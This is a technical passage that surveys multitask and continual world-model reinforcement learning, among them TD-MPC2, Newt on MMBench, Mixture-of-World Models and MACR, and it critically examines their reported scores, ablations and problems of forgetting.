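*WestWorld* extends the comparison from prediction to control. It pretrains a model on 89 environments, fine-tunes it on recordings of the target robot and uses it for planning. The baseline is a model trained from random weights on the same recordings, a comparison missing from MrCoM's tests. Pretraining raised the return from 555 to 2,254 on Hopper and from 708 to 2,135 on Walker2d, though these results have no error bars. With an older transformer, TDM, pretraining lowered the Hopper return from 242 to 155.

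Interference also grew with the number of robots. *WestWorld* compared models trained on 1 to 89 environments, with a fixed amount of data from each. TrajWorld's prediction error rose considerably with more environments, while WestWorld's changed little. WestWorld divides part of its network into several experts and mixes their outputs in proportions that depend on the robot. Replacing the experts with a single network of similar size raised the squared error on unseen robots by 34% for Walker2d, 37% for Hopper and 13% for a real Franka arm.

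## One model trained on up to 200 tasks

MrCoM must infer the robot and scenario from recent experience. If the designer knows the task, the designer can provide it as an input instead. In the cart example, labelling each transition "light" or "heavy" lets a model trained on pooled data predict gains of 0.10 and 0.05 instead of their average. The labels do not specify the mass, so they do not help with a 3-kilogram cart.

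### TD-MPC2 on 80 tasks

In 2023, Hansen and colleagues trained multitask versions of TD-MPC2 on 30 Control Suite tasks and the 50 tasks of Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm handles objects. The models learned only from recordings of 240 single-task agents, three per task, made while those agents were training. The recordings contained 545 million transitions and ranged from random to expert behaviour.

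Each task's label is an embedding $e$. Training adjusts the embeddings along with the networks' weights and keeps each embedding's length at 1 or less, which makes training more stable. Related tasks, such as opening and closing a door, ended up with similar embeddings. The similarity depended more on the body and the objects involved than on the goal.

TD-MPC2 handles different bodies by padding every state and action with zeros to a common length. A mask marks the unused action dimensions, so the planner doesn't search over them and errors in them can't distort the value targets.

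The score in the table averages success rates on Meta-World and rescaled returns on the Control Suite, with a maximum of 100.

| Model size (millions of parameters) | Score | Days of training on one graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 49.5 | 4.2 |
| 19 | 57.1 | 5.3 |
| 48 | 68.0 | 12 |
| 317 | 70.6 | 33 |

In the table, the score rises by about 8 points per doubling in model size between 19 and 48 million parameters, but by only about 1 point per doubling between 48 and 317 million. Hansen and colleagues are more optimistic. They see no sign that the score is levelling off, and describe it as rising in line with the logarithm of the model's size.

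### Other ways to use a shared model: PWM and M3PO

*PWM* (Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues, 2024) keeps the shared world model but trains a separate policy for each task. Because the model is a neural network, PWM can calculate how a small change in each action would affect the predicted return over a 16-step rollout. It uses these gradients to improve the policy directly, whereas TD-MPC2's planner samples many action sequences at every step. Training each policy takes less than ten minutes and requires no new experience. With a 48-million-parameter model, PWM earned up to 27% more reward than TD-MPC2 across the 80 tasks.

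When Georgiev and colleagues trained a single policy for 30 tasks instead, it performed poorly, and so did TD-MPC2 without its planner. They suggest that a policy is harder to share than a world model. A world model learns to predict recorded outcomes, which stay the same, while a policy learns from value estimates that keep changing during training.

PWM also benefits from smooth models, even when they are less accurate. In a toy problem, a thrown ball sticks to a wall if it hits it, so a small change in the throwing angle can abruptly change the distance the ball travels. Of two learned models, the one with the larger error (1.13 against 0.71) led to a much better throw, because it smoothed out this abrupt change and the search did not get stuck there.

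Narendra, Makarov and Panov (2025), in *M3PO*, changed how the agent explores. M3PO has a world model like TD-MPC2's, but it trains its policy only on fresh data and limits the size of each update, as PPO does. It also rewards the policy for actions whose results the model misjudged. The size of the misjudgement is

$$\epsilon_t = \Big|\big(\hat r_t + \gamma V(\hat z_{t+1})\big) - \big(r_t + \gamma V(z_{t+1})\big)\Big|$$

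The first bracket uses the model's prediction and the second uses the observed outcome. An action with an above-average $\epsilon_t$ gets a bonus in the policy update, capped so that it cannot outweigh the ordinary learning signal. In environments with random outcomes, $\epsilon_t$ can stay high however well the model has learned, so the bonus may attract the agent to noise.

M3PO and TD-MPC2 both reached about 85 to 90% of the maximum score on 80 tasks with 1,024 parallel simulators, and M3PO's results varied less. Narendra and colleagues could not reproduce TD-MPC2's published single-task results, so their version may not be a fair baseline.

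### MMBench: 200 tasks in ten domains

Multitask TD-MPC2 depended on a large dataset from specialists. In *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) asked whether one agent could learn hundreds of tasks mostly through its own trial and error. The paper, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, introduces the MMBench benchmark and an agent called Newt.

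MMBench's 200 training tasks include walking robots, robot arms, mazes, 27 Atari games and 19 new arcade-style games. Another 20 tasks are for testing transfer. States contain 3 to 128 numbers, actions contain 1 to 12, and episodes last 25 to 1,000 steps. MMBench pads all states to 128 numbers and all actions to 16, and provides masks for the unused entries. For Atari games, the state is the raw contents of the console's memory.

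Scores range from 0 to 1. They are success rates for tasks with a clear success criterion and rescaled returns for other tasks, so a perfect score is not always possible.

In the standard protocol, the agent takes 100 million steps in total, or 500,000 per task. This took 4.6 days on two consumer graphics cards.

### Newt's instructions and losses

Some MMBench tasks look the same to an agent that sees only the state. In RoboDesk, for example, the state describes the same robot and objects whether the task is to push a button or open a drawer. Numbering the tasks would distinguish them, but the model would not have learned the number of a new task.

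Newt therefore receives a written instruction that describes the body and then the goal. For example, one instruction describes a two-dimensional walker with six joints, and its goal is to run backward quickly. CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, converts the text into a vector $g$ of 512 numbers. CLIP's weights stay frozen, so it has to process each instruction only once. The vector $g$ replaces TD-MPC2's learned embedding $e$ as an input to all the other networks. Newt can also take camera images, which it processes with another frozen network, DINOv2.

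Newt keeps TD-MPC2's three prediction losses. With the published weights, the world model minimises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \lambda^t \Big[20\,\big\|\hat z_{t+1} - \bar z_{t+1}\big\|^2 + 0.1\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat r_t, r_t) + 0.1\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat q_t, q_t)\Big]$$

Here $\bar z_{t+1}$ is the encoder's target for the next latent state. The horizon $H$ is 3 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, so each step counts half as much as the one before it. CE is the cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct class.

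The discount factor $\gamma$ in the value target $q_t$ varies across tasks. Where a domain has no standard discount factor, Newt sets $\gamma$ so that the agent looks ahead about a fifth of an episode, within fixed limits. This gives $\gamma = 0.95$ for 100-step episodes and $\gamma = 0.99$ for 500-step episodes.

The standard version of Newt has about 20 million parameters. Five value networks account for 11 million of them, while the network that predicts the next latent state has only 2.6 million.

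### Why rewards and values become classes

A squared-error loss on rewards and values gives more weight to tasks with larger values, even when the relative errors are equal. Suppose one task has values near 1, another has values near 100, and the model is wrong by 10% on both. The squared errors are 0.01 and 100, so the second task has 10,000 times as much influence on the loss.

TD-MPC2 and Newt avoid this by compressing the scale and dividing it into 101 bins. PWM, which uses the same kind of prediction for rewards, gives the compression as

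$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(1+|x|)$$

This turns 1 into 0.69 and 100 into 4.62. If the bins were 0.2 apart, a value of 100 would fall between the bins at 4.6 and 4.8, and the target would assign about 92% of the probability to the lower bin and 8% to the upper. The model learns to predict these probabilities by minimising a cross-entropy loss. This loss depends on how much probability the model puts in the wrong bins, so a task doesn't dominate training merely because its rewards are large.

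### Four uses of demonstrations

An agent that starts with random actions may never find the reward in a difficult task. MMBench therefore includes 10 to 40 expert demonstrations per task, 4,020 in total. Newt uses them in four ways:

1. **Pretraining.** Before it acts in any environment, Newt trains all its learnable networks on the demonstrations for 200,000 updates. The policy copies the experts' actions and ignores the value estimates during this stage.
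2. **Constrained planning.** The value estimates are still poor when Newt starts to act, so planning at first gives worse results than the pretrained policy. Newt keeps the planner close to that policy at the start and removes this constraint gradually by the 12-millionth step.
3. **Oversampling.** Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations, however much new experience the agent has collected.
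4. **Imitation during reinforcement learning.** The policy's loss includes a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. Those recordings include actions that Newt's own planner chose, so the policy also learns to imitate the planner.

Each of pretraining, oversampling and the imitation penalty improved performance when Hansen and colleagues tested it separately, and the combination worked best.

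The demonstrations come from 200 specialist TD-MPC2 agents that each trained for at least five million steps. Together, the specialists trained for more than a billion steps, which Newt's budget of 100 million doesn't include. Newt needs far fewer recordings than multitask TD-MPC2 did, but in these experiments it still depended on specialists that had already solved the tasks.

### Newt's results

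Newt scored 0.438 overall, higher than two model-free baselines, PPO and FastTD3. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* has since reported that the model-free agent MR.Q outperforms Newt on MMBench. Without the instructions, Newt's score fell to 0.371, and the drop was largest in domains such as RoboDesk, where the state does not identify the task. On the training tasks, instructions worked about as well as numbered labels. Instructions may have an advantage on unseen tasks, although unfamiliar wording sometimes confused the agent there.

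Hansen and colleagues also varied the batch size and the size of the model, which ranged from 2 to 80 million parameters. Larger models and batches helped up to a point. The researchers suspect that the best combination of model size and batch size depends on the number of tasks, and that adding tasks would require increasing both.

Adding camera images and training for another 30 million steps raised the overall score only from 0.438 to 0.442. Scores rose by 0.125 on RoboDesk and 0.069 on Meta-World but fell by 0.029 on the Control Suite. The paper gives no scores for a model trained for the extra steps without images, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

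The next table compares Newt with the specialists after the same total number of steps. The specialists' final scores come from runs of five million steps per task, or a billion in total.

| Domain | Tasks | Newt, 20M steps | Newt, 100M | Specialists, 20M | Specialists, 100M | Specialists, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite | 21 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Control Suite, extended | 16 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
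| Meta-World | 49 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| ManiSkill3 (mainly robot arms) | 36 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| MuJoCo (Gym bodies) | 6 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| MiniArcade | 19 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Box2D (two-dimensional physics) | 8 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| RoboDesk | 6 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| OGBench (mainly mazes) | 12 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
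| Atari | 27 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

After 100 million steps, the specialists' overall score was 0.65 and Newt's was 0.44. Newt was behind in every domain, even though it had demonstrations and the specialists did not. Its early lead on the Control Suite and ManiSkill3 may have come from those demonstrations.

### Why some domains did badly

Hansen and colleagues report weak results on MuJoCo, Box2D and Atari, where Newt often scored about the same as behaviour cloning, a simpler method that only imitates the demonstrations. They suggest the tasks in these domains are too different from the others for shared training to help. Many Atari games, for instance, have little in common except their controls.

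This explanation fits Atari better than it fits Box2D or MuJoCo. The eight Box2D tasks are variations on two environments, a walking robot and a lunar lander, and MuJoCo's HalfCheetah resembles the Control Suite's cheetah. A lack of related tasks would also explain only why shared training brought no benefit, not why Newt scored 0.20 on MuJoCo when specialists with the same number of steps scored 0.64.

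On Atari, the specialists also did badly at first, so the games themselves are difficult to learn from the console's memory. On MuJoCo, the planner may be part of the problem, because Newt's policy sometimes did better without it.

Newt may also have trained too little on its data. It samples about 77 short sequences per environment step, while TD-MPC2's default settings give 256. If the specialists used those defaults, they trained on more than three times as many sequences per task. But Newt barely improved on MuJoCo, OGBench or the Control Suite between 20 and 100 million steps, even though its training increased fivefold, so more training of the same kind probably would not have closed the gap in those domains.

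### Plans of up to 48 steps

Newt trains its dynamics network on sequences of only three steps. To test how well it predicts further ahead, Hansen and colleagues had Newt plan 24 or 48 steps and carry out the entire plan without new observations, which is called open-loop control. The table gives Newt's performance under open-loop control as a share of its normal performance.

| Task | After a third of the plan | After two thirds | At the end |
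|---|---|---|---|
| *48-step plans* | | | |
| Walker Walk | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Assault (Atari) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Lunarlander Takeoff | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| *24-step plans* | | | |
| Point Maze | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Pick Screwdriver | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Poke Cube | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Push Green | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

In Hansen and colleagues' figures, open-loop performance closely matches normal performance on only two of the eight tasks, Pick Screwdriver and Push Green, although they write that it does so on most. On average, Newt kept 60% of its normal performance at the end of the 24-step plans and 24% at the end of the 48-step plans. Still, a model trained to predict three steps ahead can pick up a screwdriver with a 24-step plan, which is notable. Plans failed for the walker because its predicted motion drifted away from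 the real motion, for the lander because it did not slow down after reaching its target, and in Assault because the game contains random events that no fixed plan can account for.

### How tasks interfere with each other

Labels and instructions tell the model which task it faces, but tasks can still interfere because they share the same weights.

Suppose two tasks have losses $L_1$ and $L_2$, with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$. A training step of size $\eta$ on the sum of the losses changes $L_1$ by approximately

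$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\eta\, g_1 \cdot (g_1 + g_2)$$

If $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-3, 1)$, the sum is $(-2, 1)$. The step reduces $L_2$ by $7\eta$ but increases $L_1$ by $2\eta$, because the gradients conflict and the second is larger. Dividing $g_2$ by 3 would prevent the increase in $L_1$ but would not reduce it.

A larger network may have room to learn both tasks separately. Another approach is to give unrelated tasks different parts of the network, so that a training step for one doesn't change the weights used for the other.

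### Mixture-of-World Models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-World Models*, also published at ICLR 2026, take this modular approach with agents that learn from images. Their system, MoW, builds on STORM, a single-task world model that uses a transformer to predict the next latent state. MoW has parts that serve a few tasks each and parts that serve all of them:

- **Image encoders and decoders.** MoW has 12 pairs for 26 Atari games and 20 pairs for Meta-World's 50 tasks. Each group of tasks shares one pair, along with its own reward predictor and critic.
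- **Expert transformers.** These model the dynamics. Atari has 12 experts, of which each game uses 3, and Meta-World has 20, of which each task uses 4.
- **A shared transformer.** It combines the outputs of the selected experts and produces the memory from which MoW predicts the next latent state.
- **A shared actor.** One policy learns all the tasks from imagined 16-step rollouts.

To group the tasks, MoW collects data with random actions and trains a world model with a single encoder for about 5,000 updates. It then computes the gradient for each task, averages it within each layer and puts tasks with similar gradients in the same group. The groups stay fixed after that. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the tasks at random instead, performance fell.

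The choice of experts can change during training. A small network called the router reads the task's learned embedding $e_k$ and gives each expert a score, and MoW uses the experts with the highest scores:

$$S_k = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{MLP}(e_k)\big), \qquad J_k = \mathrm{TopK}(S_k)$$

MoW uses the same experts throughout an episode so that they can learn how its events follow from one another. Many mixture-of-experts language models instead choose experts separately for each token, which in a world model could give an expert only scattered moments from an episode. MoW also has an extra loss that encourages the router to use all the experts, and another that trains the model to identify the current task from its memory.

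MoW also balances the tasks' losses by learning a scale $\sigma_k$ for each one and minimising

$$\sum_k \left[\frac{L_k}{\sigma_k} + \ln(1+\sigma_k)\right]$$

At the best value of $\sigma_k$, a loss of 1 contributes 0.62 to the first term and a loss of 100 contributes 0.99, so a hundredfold difference in loss between tasks shrinks to a factor of 1.6. This stops tasks with large losses from dominating, but it cannot resolve conflicts between opposing gradients.

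### MoW on Atari and Meta-World

On Atari, the agents had 100,000 steps per game. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and human performance is 100%. A single MoW model averaged 110.4%, while 26 separate STORM models that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves averaged 114.2%. The MoW model took up 973 megabytes, about half the 1,978 megabytes needed for the STORM models.

MoW's scores vary widely between games, and Boxing, Krull and Gopher together account for more than half of its average. Its median score was only 37.7%, compared with 42.5% for the retrained STORM models and 58.4% in STORM's original results. MoW beat the retrained STORM models on 13 games, lost on 12 and tied on one. *One Model for All Tasks* reports a similar pattern. Its multitask agent had a higher mean but a lower median than specialists on the 26 games, and the paper bases its claim of positive transfer on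 the mean.

On Meta-World, MoW succeeded in 74.5% of attempts after 300,000 steps per task, or 15 million in total. The best model-free baseline, MOORE, reached 72.9% after 100 million steps. MOORE had the advantage of receiving the exact state, while MoW received only images. However, MoW had more time to succeed because its episodes lasted 500 steps and MOORE's lasted 150. The comparison therefore does not establish how much more efficiently MoW learns.

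Zhang and colleagues also gave TD-MPC2 a simple image encoder, and it succeeded in only 25.3% of attempts in the same environment. This setting was much harder than TD-MPC2's usual multitask setting, where it learns from states and a large set of recordings.

The Atari tests provide the best evidence for the modular design. A multitask version of STORM with task embeddings did not train effectively, and it still performed worse than MoW when given several image encoders. This suggests that the shared dynamics model is a major source of the interference. Removing MoW's experts also hurt performance much more than removing its shared transformer, which suggests that the games' dynamics have little in common. Reducing the experts from 12 to 3 lowered performance too, but it also made the model smaller, so the drop could be due to less specialisation, the smaller size, or both.

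MoW's way of separating tasks makes it harder to add new ones, because a task outside the training pool has no learned embedding for the router and hasn't been assigned to any of the groups that share an encoder.

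## Adapting a trained model to a new task

TD-MPC2 needs a substitute embedding for any task outside its training pool. In 2023, Hansen and colleagues trained a 19-million-parameter TD-MPC2 agent on 70 tasks, then trained it further on each of 10 others separately. For each new task, they hand-picked the embedding of a similar-looking old task as the starting point, such as Walker Walk for Walker Run or Door Open for Door Lock.

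After 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes in the Control Suite, these agents scored about twice as high as agents trained from random weights. The benefit varied between tasks. Hansen and colleagues suspect this is because some new tasks had no closely related task in the pool, and because the agent performed poorly on some of the related tasks.

### Newt on 20 unseen tasks

Newt can attempt a new task immediately because it is given written instructions. Hansen and colleagues tested it on MMBench's 20 held-out tasks, which include unfamiliar bodies. They trained a separate copy of Newt on each task, without demonstrations, and compared it with an agent trained from scratch.

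| Agent | Score before further training | Score after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Newt | 0.192 | 0.868 |
| Trained from scratch | 0.013 | 0.480 |

Both agents received the same amount of new data, so the gap is good evidence that the earlier training helped. It helped mostly by speeding up later learning, since a zero-shot score of 0.192 is still low.

The final score of 0.868 is not comparable with Newt's average on its own training tasks, which is about half as high, because each copy had to perform only one task and the held-out tasks may be easier. An agent trained from scratch reached 0.480 on the held-out tasks, whereas TD-MPC2 specialists averaged 0.38 on the training tasks after the same number of steps per task.

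*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar test with 28 held-out tasks and a Newt model trained for 10 million steps, a tenth of the standard number. Newt scored 0.09 before further training, 0.48 after 100,000 steps and 0.55 after 200,000. MR.Q, which does not plan, scored 0.13, 0.55 and 0.62 at the same points.

### A familiar word for an unfamiliar object

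Hansen and colleagues also tested how much Newt's zero-shot success depends on the wording of the instruction. In 10 unseen manipulation tasks, with 100 trials each, they first named the object correctly, using a word absent from the training instructions. They then called it a cube, which was wrong but familiar.

| Task type | Success with the real object's name | Success with "cube" |
|---|---|---|
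| Pushing | 0.3% | 21.0% |
| Picking | 10.5% | 0% |

Only the wording changed, so in the pushing tasks Newt could already produce behaviour that sometimes worked on the new object, but the correct word did not trigger it. In the picking tasks, the correct word worked better, so neither accurate nor familiar wording is reliably the better choice.

The training data probably explain this. Newt was trained with one fixed instruction for each of 200 tasks, so it could treat each instruction much like a task number. It had little need to learn that changing the noun changes the object but not the action. Hansen and colleagues call language understanding a bottleneck and suggest more varied instructions and pretraining on other datasets that contain language. For now, a designer can specify a new task in words, but the agent may not behave as described.

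### MACR: one embedding for physics, another for the goal

Calling an object a cube reuses the label of a familiar task. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* introduces MACR, a method that uses data to choose which label to reuse. MACR starts from a TD-MPC2 model trained on 70 tasks and adds 10 new tasks at once, the same 10 that Hansen and colleagues held out in 2023.

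The agent takes 500 random actions in each new task. MACR then tries the embeddings $e_j$ of old tasks on this short record $\mathcal{C}$ and keeps the two that fit best:

$$e^{\text{dyn}} = \arg\min_{e_j} \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}(e_j;\mathcal{C}), \qquad e^{\text{ctrl}} = \arg\min_{e_j}\big[\beta_R\mathcal{L}_R(e_j;\mathcal{C}) + \beta_Q\mathcal{L}_Q(e_j;\mathcal{C})\big]$$

The three losses are TD-MPC2's usual errors in the predicted latent state, reward and value, with the usual weights $\beta_R$ and $\beta_Q$. The encoder and latent dynamics receive $e^{\text{dyn}}$, while the reward predictor, value predictor and policy receive $e^{\text{ctrl}}$. Further training then adjusts both embeddings.

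The old task with the closest physics may not have the closest goal. Suppose the old tasks are to drive a heavy cart fast and to stop a light cart at a mark, and the new task is to stop a heavy cart at the mark. Reusing either old task's embedding would give the planner the wrong physics or the wrong reward. With separate embeddings for physics and reward, the planner can combine the heavy cart's response with the reward for stopping. The separation is imperfect because values and policies also depend on physics, so the policy learned on the light cart would still propose braking too late.

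For Walker Run, MACR took the dynamics embedding from Walker Walk Backwards and the other embedding from Walker Run Backwards. For each of Cheetah Run, Reacher Hard and Pendulum Swingup, it took both embeddings from a single old task. In the main experiments, MACR searched only old tasks from the same environment family with the same number of action dimensions, so for Walker Run it could choose only from other walker tasks. Its choice of tasks with matching bodies in the Control Suite is therefore not evidence that it can recognise a body.

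Over three random seeds, MACR consistently chose the same dynamics source in nine of the ten tasks, but the same source for reward, value and policy in only six. For Bin Picking, it chose a different source for these with each seed (pushing with a stick, pressing a button and pressing a handle). Random actions rarely complete a task, so they probably reveal little about its goal.

### Training the new tasks while protecting the old ones

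MACR next trains the model on all ten new tasks. It uses singular value decomposition to split each selected weight matrix $W$ into three factors, then replaces the middle one:

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad W' = UCV^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are directions in the layer's input, and the columns of $U$ are directions in its output. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ sets how strongly each input direction drives its matching output direction. MACR fixes $U$ and $V$ and trains only the core matrix $C$, which starts equal to $\Sigma$. A full core can connect any of these input directions to any of the output directions.

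In the published experiments, the fixed directions restrict training only loosely. MACR keeps every direction and trains full cores, which contain 4.6 million adjustable numbers in a 5-million-parameter model. Nine of the 26 matrices are square and are not restricted at all, because setting $C = U^\top W' V$ reproduces any desired $W'$. In the other 17, the fixed directions rule out some changes.

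MACR also uses distillation, which trains the adapted model to reproduce the original model's outputs. It stores 400 transitions from the best trajectories of each old task, or 28,000 in total. On these transitions, it penalises changes in the latent state, the predicted next latent state, the reward, the value and the policy. For the world model, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} = \mathcal{L}^{\text{new}}_{\text{model}} + \lambda_{\text{model}}\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{dist}}_{\text{model}}$$

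where $\lambda_{\text{model}}$ sets the weight of the old tasks. The policy has a similar loss. The agent never returns to the old environments.

Experience replay could train on the same stored transitions with TD-MPC2's ordinary losses. But its value targets depend on the current network's estimates, including estimates for actions missing from the stored data, so errors in those estimates can grow as training continues. Distillation avoids this because its targets come from the original model and never change.

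### What MACR learned and retained

The paper compares MACR with four baselines, which had the same budget of 100,000 steps per new task:

- **Experience replay** trains TD-MPC2 on the new data and the stored transitions.
- **Elastic weight consolidation (EWC)** penalises changes to weights that were important for TD-MPC2's old tasks.
- **ClonEx** explores each new task with the best old controller and keeps TD-MPC2's policy close to the original on stored states.
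- **Multitask SAC with EWC** is a model-free agent that also starts from training on the 70 old tasks.

Before any weight update, MACR averaged 10.0 out of 100 on the new tasks, the highest score of the five methods. Retrieval therefore provides a better starting point, but the resulting controller is not usable. The score also depends heavily on which random actions are sampled. With a 19-million-parameter model, three samples gave 15.2, 6.2 and 8.2.

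After further training, MACR scored 73.4 on the new tasks. The next table shows the percentage of its old-task score that each method retained. It includes plain fine-tuning, which does nothing to preserve performance on the old tasks.

| Method | Old-task score retained |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.6% |
| Experience replay | 42.0% |
| EWC | 86.0% |
| MACR | 93.5% |

Replay learned the new tasks well but forgot most of the old ones. EWC and MACR both retained the old tasks, and MACR retained them better, though that difference could be chance because there were only three seeds. MACR's clearer advantage is that it also learned the new tasks, on which EWC made limited progress.

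Performance on the old tasks was modest even before adaptation. MACR averaged 43.5 on them afterwards, which implies a starting score of about 46.5. Weak old skills also give the model less to reuse on a new task. The new task Hopper Hop remained difficult, and the original model had scored only 22 out of 100 on hopping backwards.

The ablations show which parts mattered:

| Version | 70 old tasks | 10 new tasks |
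|---|---|---|
| Full MACR | 43.5 | 73.4 |
| Without retrieval | 38.0 | 67.4 |
| One embedding, chosen by dynamics | 41.6 | 70.6 |
| One embedding, chosen by reward and value | 39.2 | 65.8 |
| Without distillation | 17.1 | 68.7 |
| Without fixed singular vectors | 28.3 | 72.9 |

Distillation had the largest effect on retention. Without it, the model kept roughly 37% of its old score, hardly more than plain fine-tuning, so the fixed singular vectors offer little protection on their own. They did help when combined with distillation, but the paper does not establish why. The size of the effect is surprising because they impose only a small restriction.

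The evidence for separate retrieval is weaker than the argument for it. Using two embeddings scored 2.8 points higher on the new tasks than using a single one chosen by dynamics, but the full method's standard deviation was 6.9. Even without retrieval, the agent scored 67.4. The paper does not include a comparison with an agent trained from random weights on the ten tasks, so it does not show how much of that score came from the old model.

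A comparison with joint training gives a rough idea of how much lower scores are when tasks are added later. The paper reports an average of 45.1 over all 80 tasks for the adapted 5-million-parameter model, while Hansen and colleagues' model of that size scored 49.5 after training on all 80 together. At 19 million parameters, the figures are 49.7 and 57.1. The larger adapted model scores higher than the smaller one but is further behind joint training, so these results do not show that larger models adapt better.

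### Must a model forget in order to learn?

Some of the trade-off between learning and forgetting comes from the way a method protects old tasks. EWC adds a penalty of the form

$$\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

where $F_i$ estimates how important weight $\theta_i$ was for the old tasks. It judges each weight separately, even when changes to several weights cancel out.

Suppose a model predicts a cart's speed gain per unit of force as $w + ue$, where $e$ is the task embedding. The light cart has $e = 1$, and the trained weights $w = 0.10$ and $u = 0$ give the correct gain of 0.10. A new heavy cart has $e = -1$ and needs a gain of 0.05. Changing the weights to $w = 0.075$ and $u = 0.025$ gives the correct gain for both carts. Distillation does not penalise this change because the light cart's prediction stays the same. EWC penalises the change in each weight because both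 weights were important for the light cart.

In MACR's ablation, removing distillation also did not raise the new-task score, so protecting old tasks does not appear to have hurt performance on new ones. But ten new tasks may be too few to use up the network's capacity. Newt's transfer test avoids the trade-off between old and new tasks by adapting a separate copy of the agent to each new task, so 20 tasks require storing 20 adapted models.

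### The cost of keeping old data

A model can continue to train on its old data if the designer keeps all of it, but this takes a lot of storage and computation at large scale. TD-MPC2's 80-task dataset has nearly 20,000 times as many transitions as MACR stores.

Keeping all earlier experience may not prevent every part of an agent from forgetting. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid-world tasks in sequence and kept all the data. On one old task, the return fell to between 0.25 and 0.51 in three runs, although the reward predictor still distinguished success from failure as well as before. Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the policy on imagined rollouts. DreamerV3's usual policy training did not restore the skill in any of the three runs. Imitating the best quarter of the rollouts, as scored by the model,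 restored it in all three without new experience. The tasks are small, but the results show why retention tests should measure the policy and the world model separately.

The world model also forgets earlier tasks when it has less old data to train on. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) measured prediction errors on a sequence of tasks. After the agents moved on to later tasks, errors on earlier ones rose for every baseline except the one with perfect memory. The paper's own model, designed for continual updates, stayed nearly as accurate. Choosing what to store can also help. *ARROW* (2026) changed DreamerV3's replay buffer without increasing its size. This improved results substantially on tasks without shared structure, but only slightly on tasks that shared structure.

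Sometimes a designer cannot keep any old data. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of a healthcare robot bound by privacy rules and a device whose pretrained model came from proprietary data. Their method, DRAGO, keeps a frozen copy of the old dynamics model $T_{\text{old}}$ and a generator that produces old-looking states and actions $(\hat s,\hat a)$. The new model $T$ minimises

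$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new data}}\,\|s' - T(s,a)\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\,\|T_{\text{old}}(\hat s,\hat a) - T(\hat s,\hat a)\|^2$$

DRAGO also rewards visits to states that the old model predicts well and the new one predicts badly, so that the agent collects real data there. The method assumes that the tasks share dynamics and differ only in their rewards and starting states.

Sun and colleagues tested DRAGO on new tasks that combine earlier skills, such as switching from jumping to running backwards. After 20 episodes of that task, a simulated cheetah earned a reward of 332 with DRAGO, 74 with ordinary continual training and 45 with training from scratch. DRAGO had the best average on six of eight such tasks. Starting from old weights can speed up early learning but hold the agent back later. After 20 episodes, ordinary continual training was ahead of training from scratch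 on seven of the eight tasks, but Sun and colleagues found that it fell behind in longer runs.

DRAGO's generator learns partly from its own earlier output, because the original data are gone. Sun and colleagues expect its samples to become less faithful as the number of tasks grows, although they did not see this in their short task sequences.

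## Does the world model or its learned representation do the work?

Newt and MR.Q are trained to minimise similar prediction errors, but only Newt uses its predictions to plan. Yet MR.Q has scored higher on MMBench, so it is unclear what a world model contributes to generalisation.

One view is that planning or imagined data lets an agent work out what to do in situations it has never experienced. The other is that learning to predict gives a network good features that make a policy and a value function easy to learn. If good features are enough, the agent doesn't need rollouts.

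### What a model can rule out

An agent without a world model can reuse stored transitions through experience replay. Its value function also generalises, so it is not obvious why a model should generalise better. In *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) give a reason by asking which value functions remain possible after an agent has seen a dataset $D$.

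They consider deterministic problems with a fixed reward function, where the true dynamics belong to a known class of models. Each model has an optimal value function $q(s,a)$, the highest return available after action $a$ in state $s$. An agent can narrow down the candidates in two ways:

- It can keep only the models that agree with every transition in $D$, then compute their optimal value functions. These form the set $H_M(D)$.
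- It can skip the models and keep every candidate value function that satisfies the Bellman equation on the recorded transitions:

$$q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \max_{a'} q(s',a') \quad \text{for every } (s,a,s') \text{ in } D$$

These form the set $H_B(D)$. Young and colleagues prove that $H_M(D) \subseteq H_B(D)$, so using a model never leaves more candidates and sometimes leaves fewer.

The example has two bits and a counter that runs down from 2 to 0. The agent gets a reward of 1 if both bits are on when the counter reaches 0. One action flips the first bit, another flips the second, and a third does nothing. The agent is given that neither bit affects the other, but not what the actions do. Its data contain each action once with both bits off and once with both on, always with the counter at 2.

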